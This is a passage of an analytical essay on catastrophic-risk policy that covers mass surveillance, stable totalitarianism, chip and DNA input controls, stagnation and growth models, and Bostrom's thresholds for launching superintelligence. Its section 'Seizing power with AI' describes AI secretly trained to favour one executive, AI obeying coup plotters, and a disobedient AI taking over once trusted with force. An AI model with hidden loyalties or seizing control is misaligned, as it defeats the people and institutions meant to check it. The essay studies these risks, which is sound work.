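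Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't claim that anyone could supply it at that price today, but he expects the falling cost of cameras, data storage and AI to make it affordable. He also thinks it could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes.

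A single country that refused to take part could ruin the scheme, for example by letting someone release a pathogen that spread everywhere. So type 1 also requires global governance strong enough to overrule a state that values privacy too highly. Bostrom compares such a state, even if it is otherwise well run, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

### False alarms

Even a very accurate monitor would accuse mostly innocent people. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass harm, which is one in a million. The monitor catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

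- It correctly flags 7,920 plotters and misses 80.
- It wrongly flags about 8 million innocent people.
- Of roughly 8,008,000 flags, 7,920 are right, or about one in a thousand.

The monitor is wrong about an innocent person only once in a thousand cases, but there are a million innocent people for every plotter.

How bad this is depends on what happens after someone is flagged. If an officer spent one working day on each case, 8 million cases would keep about 36,000 officers busy for a year, a small number for the whole world. Most of the people they contacted would lose some time and privacy. If a flag led to prison, the state would jail 8 million innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To meet even that standard, this monitor would have to cut its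 false alarms to about one in 10,000 people.

A second check could help a great deal. If it cleared 99.9 per cent of the innocent people flagged and kept 99 per cent of the plotters, about 8,000 innocent people and 7,840 plotters would remain. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both checks would probably flag a vaccine researcher who handles dangerous viruses.

The 80 missed plotters may matter more than the false alarms. The system has failed if each of them could destroy a city, and failed completely if each could start a pandemic that kills billions. It would have to catch more than 99.98 per cent of plotters for the expected number of misses to fall below one. Operators can catch more plotters by flagging weaker signs, but they then flag more innocent people too. A more destructive technology therefore requires a harsher system.

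### Bostrom's reservations

Building a surveillance system like this would take years, but a dangerous discovery could spread online within days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is a risk even if nobody intends to use those powers. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool if it fell into the wrong hands.

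He lists other drawbacks. People who believe that everything they do is on record may become bland and conventional. An intolerant majority could force its views on everyone, since dissenters would have nowhere to hide. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a harmful ideology took hold in it, it might permanently block experiments that could show people a better way to live. One safeguard he suggests is requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. This protects people only while the parties stay independent, which is hard to guarantee under a government with no rival.

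Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, but he declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He suggests that a carefully run system built in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny if it prevented a worse one from being built in a panic. Critics sometimes miss how limited his conclusion is. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, presented his plan as a cure for everything, and its author admitted the wording was sloppy after a reader objected. Still, even a limited argument for such a system is dangerous when a government that already wants one can use it as a justification.

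### Whether a tyranny could last

Surveillance can make a society oppressive, but a dystopia also has to last. The economist Bryan Caplan examines this in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, and both the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Most of the evidence Caplan finds suggests that these outcomes were lucky rather than inevitable.

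Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler's own generals had favoured a less aggressive policy. The communist regimes were most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, so their people's misery does not explain their fall. They were vulnerable when power passed to new leaders. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms. Caplan believes the Soviet Union could have survived if its leaders had considered only hard-liners for the top job.

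These leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact with such countries, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then falls behind and may eventually become easy to conquer. A world government would have no outsiders for its officials to envy or fear, so it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind a rival. The same is largely true of a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*.

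Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make a tyranny last longer. The later Soviet leaders kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and cameras in every home would not have exposed the doubters at the top of the party. He is more worried about technologies that could expose them, such as brain scans or genetic tests for independent thinking. Longer lifespans would also help a tyranny last, because the tyrant might never need a successor.

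If this is right, even a High-tech Panopticon in one country would not create a lasting dystopia while freer countries survived. The danger is in combining it with the world authority that Bostrom thinks a type 1 vulnerability could require. AI might also search officials' messages for signs of doubt, in place of Caplan's brain scans. But a careful doubter could keep quiet, and Caplan notes that Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear.

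A totalitarian world might still suffer the disasters it was meant to prevent. Officials in such regimes are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan grants that these regimes can deal effectively with a danger once they take it seriously. But they can also be catastrophes themselves. He cites estimates that the Soviets killed about 20 million civilians, the Nazis 25 million and Mao's regime 65 million.

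Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezer, which an inspector might search for anthrax, or over their life. Caplan calls this best-case thinking because it assumes that inspectors will only look in freezers.

On the economics site Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. The Forecasting Research Institute's typical expert gives a higher chance, 10 per cent, to an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. A reader who accepted both numbers would worry more about the catastrophe, unless she thought that a millennium of tyranny would be far worse or that efforts at prevention would raise the 5 per cent. Caplan warns that people who turn to world government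 for protection could bring about a greater danger than the one they fear. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, stresses, however, that this outcome would require several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself.

### Seizing power with AI

A small group might also use AI to take power without any mandate to prevent disasters. Until now, seizing a country has required the help of many people. When hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, they held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases at one point, as Bostrom mentions in a note. The coup still collapsed within days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament.

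Soldiers, police and officials can refuse a ruler's orders. AI systems that did their work would remove this check if they obeyed whoever controlled them. A head of government could order the systems to follow him personally, or engineers at an AI company could secretly train them to favour its chief executive. The new ruler could then ignore election results, because nobody able to enforce them would do so. If machines also did most other work, the ruler would not need citizens for their labour or taxes, and a general strike would achieve nothing.

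Bostrom imagines a version of this in which a ruler's centralised AI police force puts down all resistance and robots replace workers. He finds some comfort in it, since the ruler would have less reason to kill people and enough wealth to give everyone a high standard of living. But citizens would have no way to make the ruler share that wealth.

For the plan to work, the group's AI must be far ahead of everyone else's, or opponents could use their own AI to resist. It must control enough weapons or machines to act in the physical world. It must also obey the group, which is not a safe assumption after the Hugging Face incident. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that an attempted coup would make it much easier for a disobedient AI to take over, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with force and could not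 easily use other people to keep those systems in check.

Someone might use AI to start a coup and then lose control of it. AI that reliably follows orders would remove the danger of losing control but make the danger of a coup worse, because it would obey a plotter as readily as anyone else. It matters whose orders a system will refuse, and whether people outside the company or government that runs it can check this.

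### Fear of catastrophe and the world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, argues that fear of catastrophe is the most likely route to a world dictatorship. Borrowing from Christianity, he calls this dictator, or a system ruling in his place, the Antichrist. Deseret News (2025) reported that Thiel sees "one-world governance" as people's default answer to every existential risk. For example, people who worry about nuclear weapons ask for a United Nations with real power to control them. In Christianity Daily's *Peter Thiel Warns of Coming Antichrist and Future ‘Totalitarian’ Regime*, he gives the Antichrist's slogan as "peace and safety", which sounds very different when the alternative is the destruction of everything.

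Two novelists Thiel admires, Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, imagined a charismatic man who comes to rule the world. An interviewer in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* points out that neither novelist explains how the man takes power. Thiel's answer, given in an interview, is that the ruler talks about Armageddon and existential risk "nonstop" and presents regulation as the cure. Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, quotes this answer with approval in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. According to the summary in *EA as Antichrist*, the result would be a stagnant global state, and AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. Thiel said at Oxford in 2023 that people should perhaps fear a totalitarian world state more than Armageddon, according to The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?*.

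Thiel restated the case in the religious magazine First Things in 2026. Fortune (2026) objected that the Antichrist he describes looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. That is good reason to suspect his motives, but a self-interested argument can still be sound. The history of nuclear weapons is a better objection. For decades, people on both sides of the Cold War feared annihilation by arsenals that peaked at about 70,000 warheads, but the result was some arms treaties and no world government. In 2008, Caplan himself thought a world government unlikely for the time being because countries were tending to break up.

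Talk of catastrophe has not led governments to build such a system, but an actual catastrophe might. After the loss of several cities, governments could do things that voters would have rejected a month earlier, and they would design the system in a hurry. Someone who shares Thiel's fear of a world state therefore has a reason to support modest regulation now, if it makes such a catastrophe less likely.

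### Controlling inputs instead of people

The best reply to the case for mass surveillance is that governments can control a few scarce inputs and leave most people alone. Nuclear weapons are the main precedent. Fissile material is so hard to produce that more than seventy years after Hiroshima only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group ever has. Treaties and inspections helped, and they didn't require searching everyone's home. Bostrom recommends a similar approach in biology. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, so that individuals could not buy their own synthesis machines. He would also have suppliers check their customers' identities and some laboratories check their staff's backgrounds.

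This also greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose 10,000 customers order potentially dangerous DNA and ten of them are plotters. A monitor as accurate as the earlier one would flag about ten plotters and ten innocent customers, few enough for an investigator to visit them all. Half its flags would be right, instead of one in a thousand. Flags are more reliable because the monitor checks a much smaller group in which plotters are far more common, but this works only if plotters have to order DNA.

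Advanced AI chips look like a suitable input for the same reason. Only a few factories can make the best ones, and training a leading model takes many of them in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can find these data centres without reading anyone's messages.

Controlling an input works while the input is necessary, scarce and hard to hide. Cheaper technology weakens all three conditions. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 10,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve the number every year. After ten years it takes about ten chips, and inspectors again have to search ordinary offices and homes. Stealing a trained model could have the same effect much sooner, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In biology, the synthesisers that Suleyman's professor described already fit on a garage bench. Bostrom gives the example of enriching uranium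 with lasers, which could make weapons material easier to produce. He thinks the world would be better off if enrichment became harder.

Input controls are also weaker when rules differ between countries. A plotter can seek dangerous pathogens where the rules are lax, and Bostrom adds that the rules cover physical samples better than information. Closing these gaps requires agreement among the countries that make or sell the input, which is far less demanding than a world government. Controls are useless for inputs that are already everywhere, such as the glass and batteries used to make bombs in Bostrom's hypothetical.

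Even controls that will eventually fail can be worth having. Ten years is enough time to develop vaccines and other defences that protect people without surveillance, or to learn that a feared weapon is harder to make than anyone thought. Suleyman's fourth premise is therefore too strong while an essential input stays scarce. It becomes more plausible if destructive tools come to need only common materials and defences have not caught up.

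Chip controls also affect who could seize power. If a government lets only two companies buy enough chips to build the most capable systems, it becomes harder for a terrorist to build such a system. But fewer rivals would be able to resist if one of those companies, or the government itself, turned its AI against everyone else. Inspectors would have to check what the permitted companies are training and whose instructions it follows, as well as who has the chips.

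## How going without new technology could end in stagnation or collapse

A society that doesn't build AI at all could avoid both an AI catastrophe and the surveillance meant to prevent one. Suleyman's fifth premise is meant to rule out this option. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that technologically stagnant societies are "historically unstable and prone to collapse" and eventually lose the capacity to solve problems. This counts against a decision not to build superintelligence only if giving it up would bring technology in general close to a halt, the halt would leave people unable to handle their problems, and those problems would destroy the society or keep it in lasting danger.

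### What happened to stagnant societies

The bibliography of *The Coming Wave* includes Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), which may be a source for the historical claim. Diamond's best-known cases, such as Easter Island and Norse Greenland, are small, isolated societies. In his account, they ruined their environment or failed to adapt when conditions changed, which is different from failing to invent.

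The archaeologist Joseph Tainter offers better support in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers and specialists. The early additions are cheap and useful, but later ones cost more and achieve less. The Roman Empire at first paid for its army with plunder from its conquests. When the conquests stopped, emperors had to raise taxes and put less silver in the coins, until many of their subjects gained little from the empire's survival. A society in this position has no reserves left for the next invasion or bad harvest. New technology or a new source of energy can postpone collapse by making solutions cheap again, so stagnation plays a role in Tainter's theory. But the theory's main cause of collapse is the rising cost of complexity, which a stagnant society could avoid by keeping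 its government simple.

Counting past collapses can't show whether stagnation causes collapse, because stagnation used to be so common. *How Progress Ends* (Frey, 2025) describes it as the norm for most of human history. Nearly all societies before 1800 were therefore stagnant by modern standards, both those that collapsed and those that lasted for centuries. To test whether stagnation was the cause, a historian would have to compare stagnant societies with inventive ones, of which there were few.

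Some of Frey's own cases ended in collapse and others did not. Song China, the Dutch Republic and Victorian Britain all led the world in technology and then lost their lead. The Mongols conquered Song China while it was still among the most inventive societies on earth. Britain and the Netherlands fell behind and are now rich, stable democracies that use other people's inventions. Japan's economy grew fast and then stagnated from the 1990s, without any threat to the country's political order. The Soviet Union did collapse after its surges of progress ended. Frey argues that new ideas need decentralisation, that spreading them widely needs bureaucracy, and that stagnation follows when institutions fail to adapt. If so, bad institutions may cause both stagnation and collapse, and a country with good institutions that chose to forgo one technology would not necessarily collapse as the Soviet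 Union did.

Tokugawa Japan is the clearest counterexample. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled for more than 250 years, from 1603 to 1868. They tightly restricted foreign trade from the 1630s and kept the country at peace for most of their rule. The population stayed near 30 million from the early eighteenth century until the mid-nineteenth. Farmers improved their methods and scholars studied Dutch books, but Japan missed the industrial revolution. The country was stable, but famines killed hundreds of thousands of people, and leaving the country was a capital offence. American warships arrived in 1853 with guns that the shogun could not match, and his government fell fifteen years later.

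The example of the warships suggests that it is dangerous to stagnate while rivals advance, which is a narrower and more defensible version of Suleyman's claim. Caplan's account of the Soviet collapse fits this version too, since Soviet leaders lost faith partly by comparing their country with richer ones. A government thinking of giving up AI on its own should take this danger seriously. If every country gave it up, no rival would gain an advantage from AI, and history would give much less reason to expect a collapse.

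### Why growth could stop anyway

Economists have a separate reason to worry about stagnation. Over the long run, living standards rise because people find new ideas, such as a better seed or a faster chip, that everyone can use at the same time. The supply of new ideas depends on how many people are looking and how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, measured research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the number of researchers it takes. By the 2010s, it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Productivity also fell in crop research and medicine. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort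 every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

That cannot go on for long. If the number of researchers doubles every 13 years, it grows about 200-fold in a century. The United States has roughly 1.5 million researchers now, so it would need about 300 million, which is nearly its whole population.

Jones combined this finding with falling birth rates in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). A simplified version of his equation is

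*g* = *cL* / *A*^*b*

where *g* is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of ideas already found and *c* is a constant. The exponent *b* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy put it at about 3. More researchers raise growth, while each discovery makes the next one harder.

Suppose growth starts at 2 per cent a year and living standards rise in step with ideas. If the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows to about 0.3 per cent after a century. People are then 1.9 times as rich as at the start, and they keep getting richer. If the number of researchers instead shrinks by 1 per cent a year for ever, each generation adds less than the one before, and living standards approach a ceiling of 1.9 times their starting level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because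 living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 per cent probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports a central projection of a peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and in more than half of all countries and areas the figure is below 2.1, roughly the number needed to replace the parents. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports that China's population is projected to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100. The UN has postponed its next revision to 2027, and *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a November 2026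 newsletter article about the UN, notes that other demographers expect an earlier and much lower peak.

Even so, the slowdown would take a long time. Only a small fraction of people do research, and the number of researchers could keep rising for decades after total population peaks, as poorer countries educate more scientists. The population also might not decline permanently. Some communities still have large families, and if their children do the same, they will eventually make up enough of the population for it to grow again. Jones's equation is a reason to expect slower growth over the next century, and perhaps stagnation after that, but it does not imply that a society without superintelligence would stop solving problems within a few decades.

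AI could change the forecast, because *L* need not count only humans. An AI system that does the work of a scientist adds to the number of researchers, and a company can copy it. This is a more persuasive economic argument for powerful AI than Suleyman's appeal to history, though it calls for AI that can do research, which need not be superintelligent.

### The risk of standing still

Stagnation might be dangerous even if it caused no society to collapse. A world that stopped developing technology today would still have nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to modify viruses. Each year would bring some chance that somebody used them to cause a catastrophe. Stopping at this level is therefore a state risk, meaning that the total risk grows the longer the world stays there.

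If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year and nothing changes it, the chance of one is about 18 per cent over a century, 63 per cent over 500 years and 98 per cent over 2,000. A halt that looks safe to the people who order it can therefore be very dangerous for their descendants.

Nature poses a much smaller risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. At that rate, the risk over 500 years is under 0.06 per cent. So the danger of stagnation depends on which technologies a society has when it stops developing new ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such disasters happened often enough,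 one of the standoffs would presumably end in war.

MacAskill makes a similar case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber partway up a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. If technology had stopped in the 1920s, people would have gone on burning fossil fuels with no solar panels or nuclear power to replace them, and would eventually have faced a climate disaster. Stopping now might leave humanity stuck in a period when people can engineer pathogens but can't defend well against them. He worries about the loss to future generations if civilisation never gets past such a period.

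Both arguments depend on the hazard staying high, but a society can lower some hazards without inventing anything. Governments could use existing methods to dismantle nuclear weapons or make laboratories more secure. The hazard could also rise without new discoveries, as knowledge and equipment reach more people. Bostrom expects it to rise even without superintelligence because other powerful technologies will appear, but that forecast would not apply to a world that had stopped inventing altogether.

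### Whether faster growth is safer

In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner argues that stagnation is the risky course and that growth leads to safety. He and Trammell turned this argument into a mathematical model. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund focused on AI, so he has a financial interest in its development, but anyone can check the model's derivation.

They start by assuming that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A society moves through a sequence of levels, some more dangerous than others, and its total risk is the sum of the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. If *X* is the total, the chance of surviving for ever is *e*^−*X*. For example, if one stage has a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, spending 100 years in it adds 0.2 to *X*, while spending 50 years adds 0.1. Moving faster shortens the exposure, even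 though the society reaches the most dangerous level sooner.

Survival is possible only if *X* is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why it might. In their model, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. In a poor society, extra consumption matters a great deal, so the planner accepts the danger. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner therefore spends more on safety, and the hazard falls after rising at first. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward.

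Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate the model with growth of 2 per cent a year and a hazard today of 0.1 per cent, matching a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. In this simulation, the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises this chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

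By the same arithmetic, standing still for ten years at today's level of risk would lower the chance of survival by a little over half a percentage point. If that delay cut the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, it would more than make up for the loss. In this model, a halt of a few years adds little risk, but a permanent halt looks terrible because the risk accumulates without limit.

The result could weaken or reverse if any of several assumptions fails. One is that all technologies, including protective ones, speed up together. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the safety measures cut the hazard to a quarter of its previous level. If other technologies raise the hazard by less than a factor of two over the same period, total risk stays finite. If they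 accelerate and raise it by more than that, total risk grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain. Rushing to build superintelligence while research on controlling it continued at its old pace would be this kind of uneven acceleration. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which explains the model in plain language, suggests that even a few years of choosing which technologies come first could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

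Whether stopping is safer also depends on how much of the danger is step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If each experiment in a series has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world, running them faster brings the danger forward without changing the total risk, and never running them avoids it completely. If running two at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the first, speed adds to the total. When all the risk is of this kind, a complete stop is the safest policy.

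In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider both kinds of danger together and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that this rate can still have a limit, because growing too fast makes new experiments more dangerous, even though growing too slowly leaves people exposed to existing dangers. Since launching a superintelligence is mostly a step risk, a world could choose a high growth rate overall and still hold back on that launch.

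The planner is the least realistic part of the model. Shulman and Thornley, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, argue that governments do far less about existential risk than they should. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum discussion of an early version of the paper, objects that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, no matter how rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a lack of coordination could stop the hazard from falling. In its transformative AI scenario, the systems' values might also become fixed before anyone realised that more consumption was raising the risk, and the safety measures might then never be taken.

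Even a perfect planner will never spend enough on safety to make long-term survival possible if extra consumption stays appealing enough as people get richer. In that case, faster growth can bring a catastrophe sooner. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner acknowledged that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if a bigger economy adds a lot of risk and research quickly becomes less productive. Bloom and colleagues found such a fall in research productivity.

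*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, another online discussion, includes the objection that a society facing a very high peak of risk can do more than choose how fast to grow. It can also lower the peak by spending a larger share of its money on safety while growing at the same rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner could accept most of this. They write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

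### Going without superintelligence alone

These arguments are all about stopping or slowing technology in general. A ban on superintelligence would stop one project. Biologists could still develop vaccines and engineers could still build reactors, and both could keep using today's AI systems. Vaccines, antibiotics, computers and solar panels were all developed without superintelligence. So a reader can accept everything Jones, MacAskill, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say about stagnation and still think superintelligence should never be built.

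Suleyman could reply that no government can ban superintelligence without restricting a great deal of ordinary computing and research, because AI has so many uses. Those restrictions would do real harm, but how much depends on how the ban is written and enforced. He could also argue that the problems people face are too hard to solve without superintelligence. He lists climate change, ageing populations and sustainable food, and pandemics are another example.

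The second reply needs a separate argument for each problem, because people can easily imagine a technology that fixes everything. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* defines "horizon bias" as the tendency to believe that anything people can imagine achieving with technology is within reach. Its examples include cancer, climate change and Covid-19.

Dealing with climate change largely means building more of the technology we already have. Solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and nuclear reactors can replace most fossil fuels, but limited grid capacity, slow permitting, lack of money and political resistance hold them back. Emissions from steel, cement and long flights are harder to cut and need better methods, which ordinary engineering may well supply. A superintelligence might find a very cheap way to take carbon dioxide out of the air, but relying on this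 would be risky.

Feeding people requires it even less. Farmers already grow enough for everyone, and most hunger comes from poverty and war. The UN projects that the world's population will peak about a quarter above today's level, so food production will have to rise. But many farmers in Africa harvest far less than their land could yield with better seed, fertiliser and irrigation. Growing more food without clearing forests is harder, but plant breeders can work on it with the tools they have.

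An ageing population has fewer workers for each pensioner. Later retirement, higher productivity and machines that do more of the care work can all help, as can immigration for the countries that attract it. Stopping people from growing old is a separate and much harder problem, and nobody knows how to solve it. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop therapies that restore old people to youthful health. This is probably the strongest case for needing a superintelligence, because so many people die of age-related disease every day, though biologists might slow ageing considerably without one.

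Pandemics are the hardest case to judge. Scientists designed a leading Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing took most of the year, and a better designer would not have removed those delays. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and sewage monitoring would help against almost any respiratory virus, whether natural or engineered. A superintelligence might be necessary if attackers could design new pathogens faster than human scientists could respond. But attackers would most likely gain that ability from very advanced AI, so an effective ban on such AI would weaken both attackers and defenders.

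## Comparing building now with never building

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. Bostrom counts these deaths against never building superintelligence, because he expects it to cure diseases and reverse ageing. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette. He thinks this is misleading because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas people who don't build superintelligence will still die, most of them within a few decades. He prefers to compare humanity to a heart patient who may die during bypass surgery but will die of her disease without it.

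Whether a patient should have a risky operation depends on how likely it is to kill her and how much longer she would live if it worked. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to everyone at once. He starts with a deliberately crude choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it.

### Bostrom's threshold

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, everyone would keep a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death and could expect about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. A launch then gives the average person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and it raises life expectancy if

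(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Even at a 90 per cent risk of universal death, the average person could expect 140 more years of life, compared with 40 without the launch. The risk above which launching would lower life expectancy is much smaller if success achieves less. If success gave people only 60 more years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to cure, that threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

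The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of death without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. In the 1,400-year case, 1/*m*₀ is 40 years and 1/*m*₁ is 1,400 years. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good life is before and after the launch. If life became twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97 to 98.6 per cent in the 1,400-year case, and from 33 to 67 per cent in the 60-year case.

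Multiplying quality by length can give odd results. A life of 1,400 years that was a tenth as good as today's would count as 140 ordinary years, so the formula would justify taking a 71 per cent risk of death to get it. Many people would refuse such a life even if it carried no risk.

The formula also leaves out lasting oppression, because it allows only two outcomes of a launch, success or everyone's death. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and infers that the highest tolerable chance of launching one could be above 97 per cent, plausibly even 100 per cent. But the survivors might live under a permanent tyranny. His assumption that both quality weights are positive rules out a future worse than death.

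Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the formula and still oppose building, because they think universal death is almost certain. For anyone who puts the risk at 10 or 50 per cent, whether to build depends on whether the formula includes the right considerations.

### How much a very long life is worth

The 97 per cent figure depends on valuing a life of 1,400 years 35 times as highly as one of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value life this way. Few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, although under the simple formula accepting is as good as declining.

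He therefore considers a version in which each extra year adds less value than the one before, and takes the rate of decline from research in health economics. This makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, and lowers the threshold from 97 to about 93 per cent. It still implies that a person should accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double her remaining years, which is hardly more believable than the coin flip. For the threshold to fall to 10 per cent, she would have to think a life of 1,400 years only about 11 per cent more valuable than the one she already expects.

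Some people hold something like this view. Bostrom describes a "full cup" position, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. He suspects it appeals to people because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. Offered a shorter time in excellent health instead of a year in their current condition, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living even in poor health, but little evidence of how much anyone would value a ninth century of life.

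Discounting the future makes a much larger difference. Suppose people care 3 per cent less about their own well-being for each year they have to wait for it, a rate that Bostrom uses when he asks how long to delay a launch. With a discount rate *r*, the threshold becomes

*x* < 1 − (*m*₁ + *r*) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

and falls from 97 to 44 per cent. A year of life a century from now counts for only about a twentieth of a year now, so most of the 1,400 years add almost nothing. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would go back up to 72 per cent, because people would start to enjoy the improvement at once.

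People disagree about whether anyone should discount their own future like this. Someone who cares less about her life at 70 than about her life at 30 may be short-sighted. But anyone who uses the 97 per cent figure has to care as much about the year 3000 as about next year, which hardly anybody does.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in this calculation, judging a choice by its effects on people who already exist. On the impersonal view, the right measure is total value, including the lives of people who might come to exist. He worked out the consequences of that view more than twenty years earlier.

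In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagines that humanity eventually settles the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, it could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. His estimate is far higher if computers could run human minds.

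Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, even though these numbers look like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve. If the settled future lasted a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1 per cent of it, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain at least as much.

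On the person-affecting view, the same cut is worth a delay of little more than a year. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, so a delay of 15 months costs as many lives. (This assumes that a successful launch would stop those deaths immediately, which is generous, since new treatments take time to test and manufacture.)

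The views differ so much because they count different losses as irreplaceable. People who die during a delay can't benefit from superintelligence when it arrives. On the person-affecting view that loss is final, but on the impersonal view other people are born and the total hardly changes. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom says that if nobody now alive could expect to benefit from settling space, existing people would lose about 40 years each through extinction, which he puts in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. On the impersonal view, extinction would destroy nearly everything of value that could ever exist.

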